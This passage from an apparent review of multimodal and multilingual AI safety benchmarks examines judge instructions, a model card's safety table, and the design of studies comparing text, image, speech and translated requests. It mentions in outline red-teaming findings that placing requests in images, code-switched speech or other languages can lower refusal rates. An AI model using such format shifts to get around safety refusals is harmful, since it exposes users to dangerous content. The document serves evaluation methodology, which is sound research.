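Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge both halves of Lingua-SafetyBench, but gave it different instructions for each. The instructions for text-dominant answers describe the question as harmful, while those for image-dominant answers describe it as "textually safe". Neither set lists the image among the judge's inputs, so GPT-5 may have missed harm in answers that were dangerous only when read with the image.

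Results from a second judge, the safety classifier Qwen-Guard, give some idea of how much the separate instructions for the two halves could matter, because Qwen-Guard needed none. In English and Chinese, the gap between the halves was 9.8 points with GPT-5 as judge and 5.6 with Qwen-Guard. In the other languages, it was 16.2 and 13.6. For Gemma-3 in English and Chinese, the text-dominant half's rate was 7.5 points higher than the other half's with GPT-5 but 1.1 points lower with Qwen-Guard. The size of the gap, and for Gemma-3 its direction, therefore depends on the judge. The judges differ in more than their instructions, so these changes can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

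Published figures can also look like a comparison of formats when they compare something else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has a safety table with one row for text, one for multilingual requests and one for images:

| Evaluation | Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|
| Text to text safety | +0.10% |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% |
| Image to text safety | −0.33% |

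Each figure is a change from the previous model in the same evaluation. The table gives no absolute rates, so it can't show which format is safer. Suppose that a positive figure means more violations. If Gemini 3.0 Pro had broken the rules in 1% of text tests and 5% of image tests, the new rates would be 1.10% and 4.67%. If the old rates had been 5% for text and 1% for images, the new ones would be 5.10% and 0.67%. The table fits both cases, but images are the more dangerous format only in the first.

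Anyone who copies the card's figures without their colours could get the direction of change wrong. The card describes the figures as changes "in performance" and marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but it labels the two positive safety figures "non-egregious", which suggests that they are increases in violations.

Adding up the changes across several cards doesn't solve the problem, because it would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests. Google DeepMind had revised its automated evaluations and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The figures in this card are also small, and Google expects some variation in its automated results. Its manual review found that nearly all the losses were either false positives or not egregious. The table supports the conclusion that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as safe as its predecessor on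 each evaluation.

### Comparing the designs

The table below shows which other explanations each comparison addressed. A dash means it is unclear whether the comparison addressed that explanation. All the studies measured safety except the one by Sun and colleagues, which measured accuracy on harmless questions.

| Comparison | Requests matched | Whole request moved | Understanding tested | Judge checked per format | Paired analysis |
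|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: text- and image-dominant halves | No | No | No | By language and model only | No |
| Liu and colleagues: CSR-Bench | Reworded | No | No | Overall only | No |
| Two-phase study with human raters | Mostly, some details differ | In 89 of 363 | No | People rated every answer, blind to format | Yes, in a regression |
| Derner and Batistič | Yes | Yes | No | Spot checks | No |
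| Lee and colleagues: whole request in an image | Yes | Yes | With harmless passages only | Judge not named | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, apart from some screenshots | Yes | Yes, by transcription | – | – |
| Aloufi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, before scoring | Small overall sample | – |
| Wang and colleagues: VoxSafeBench | Yes | Yes | Partly: models also judged whether the content was unsafe | – | – |
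| Ceccatelli and colleagues: SpeechJBB | Yes | Yes | Benign twins and deflection labels | Yes, 45 answers per condition | Across models only |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Yes | In some versions | Yes | – | No, each format keeps its own understood requests |
| Nawal and colleagues: translated requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, by summary | In three languages | Yes, on matched requests |
| Zhou, Yao and colleagues | Yes | No, one part by design | For one model | Too few answers per version | Yes |

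None of these comparisons clearly meets all five conditions. Nawal and colleagues come closest, although they had no native speakers to check the judge in the lower-resource languages.

"Yes" entries in the same column can also mean different things. Ceccatelli and colleagues report that refusals fell significantly when speakers mixed two languages other than English (*p* = 0.012). Their test uses nine observations, one average per model. It supports the claim that the drop is common among models of this kind, but it doesn't use the pairing of individual requests, so it can't show how often a model changed its answer to the same request.

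Some of these researchers were looking for failures rather than measuring the effect of format, so the number of conditions a study meets doesn't measure its overall quality. Derner and Batistič call their work red teaming, and the red teamers in the two-phase study were asked to break the models. A search for failures succeeds if it finds a real failure that others can reproduce. A developer who learns that a model gives harmful answers to a fifth of the Slovenian requests in one test has good reason to fix the problem before anyone knows whether the image, the language or a misreading caused it. But it is a mistake to subtract a failure rate for typed text from the rate found in such a search and call the difference a format effect.
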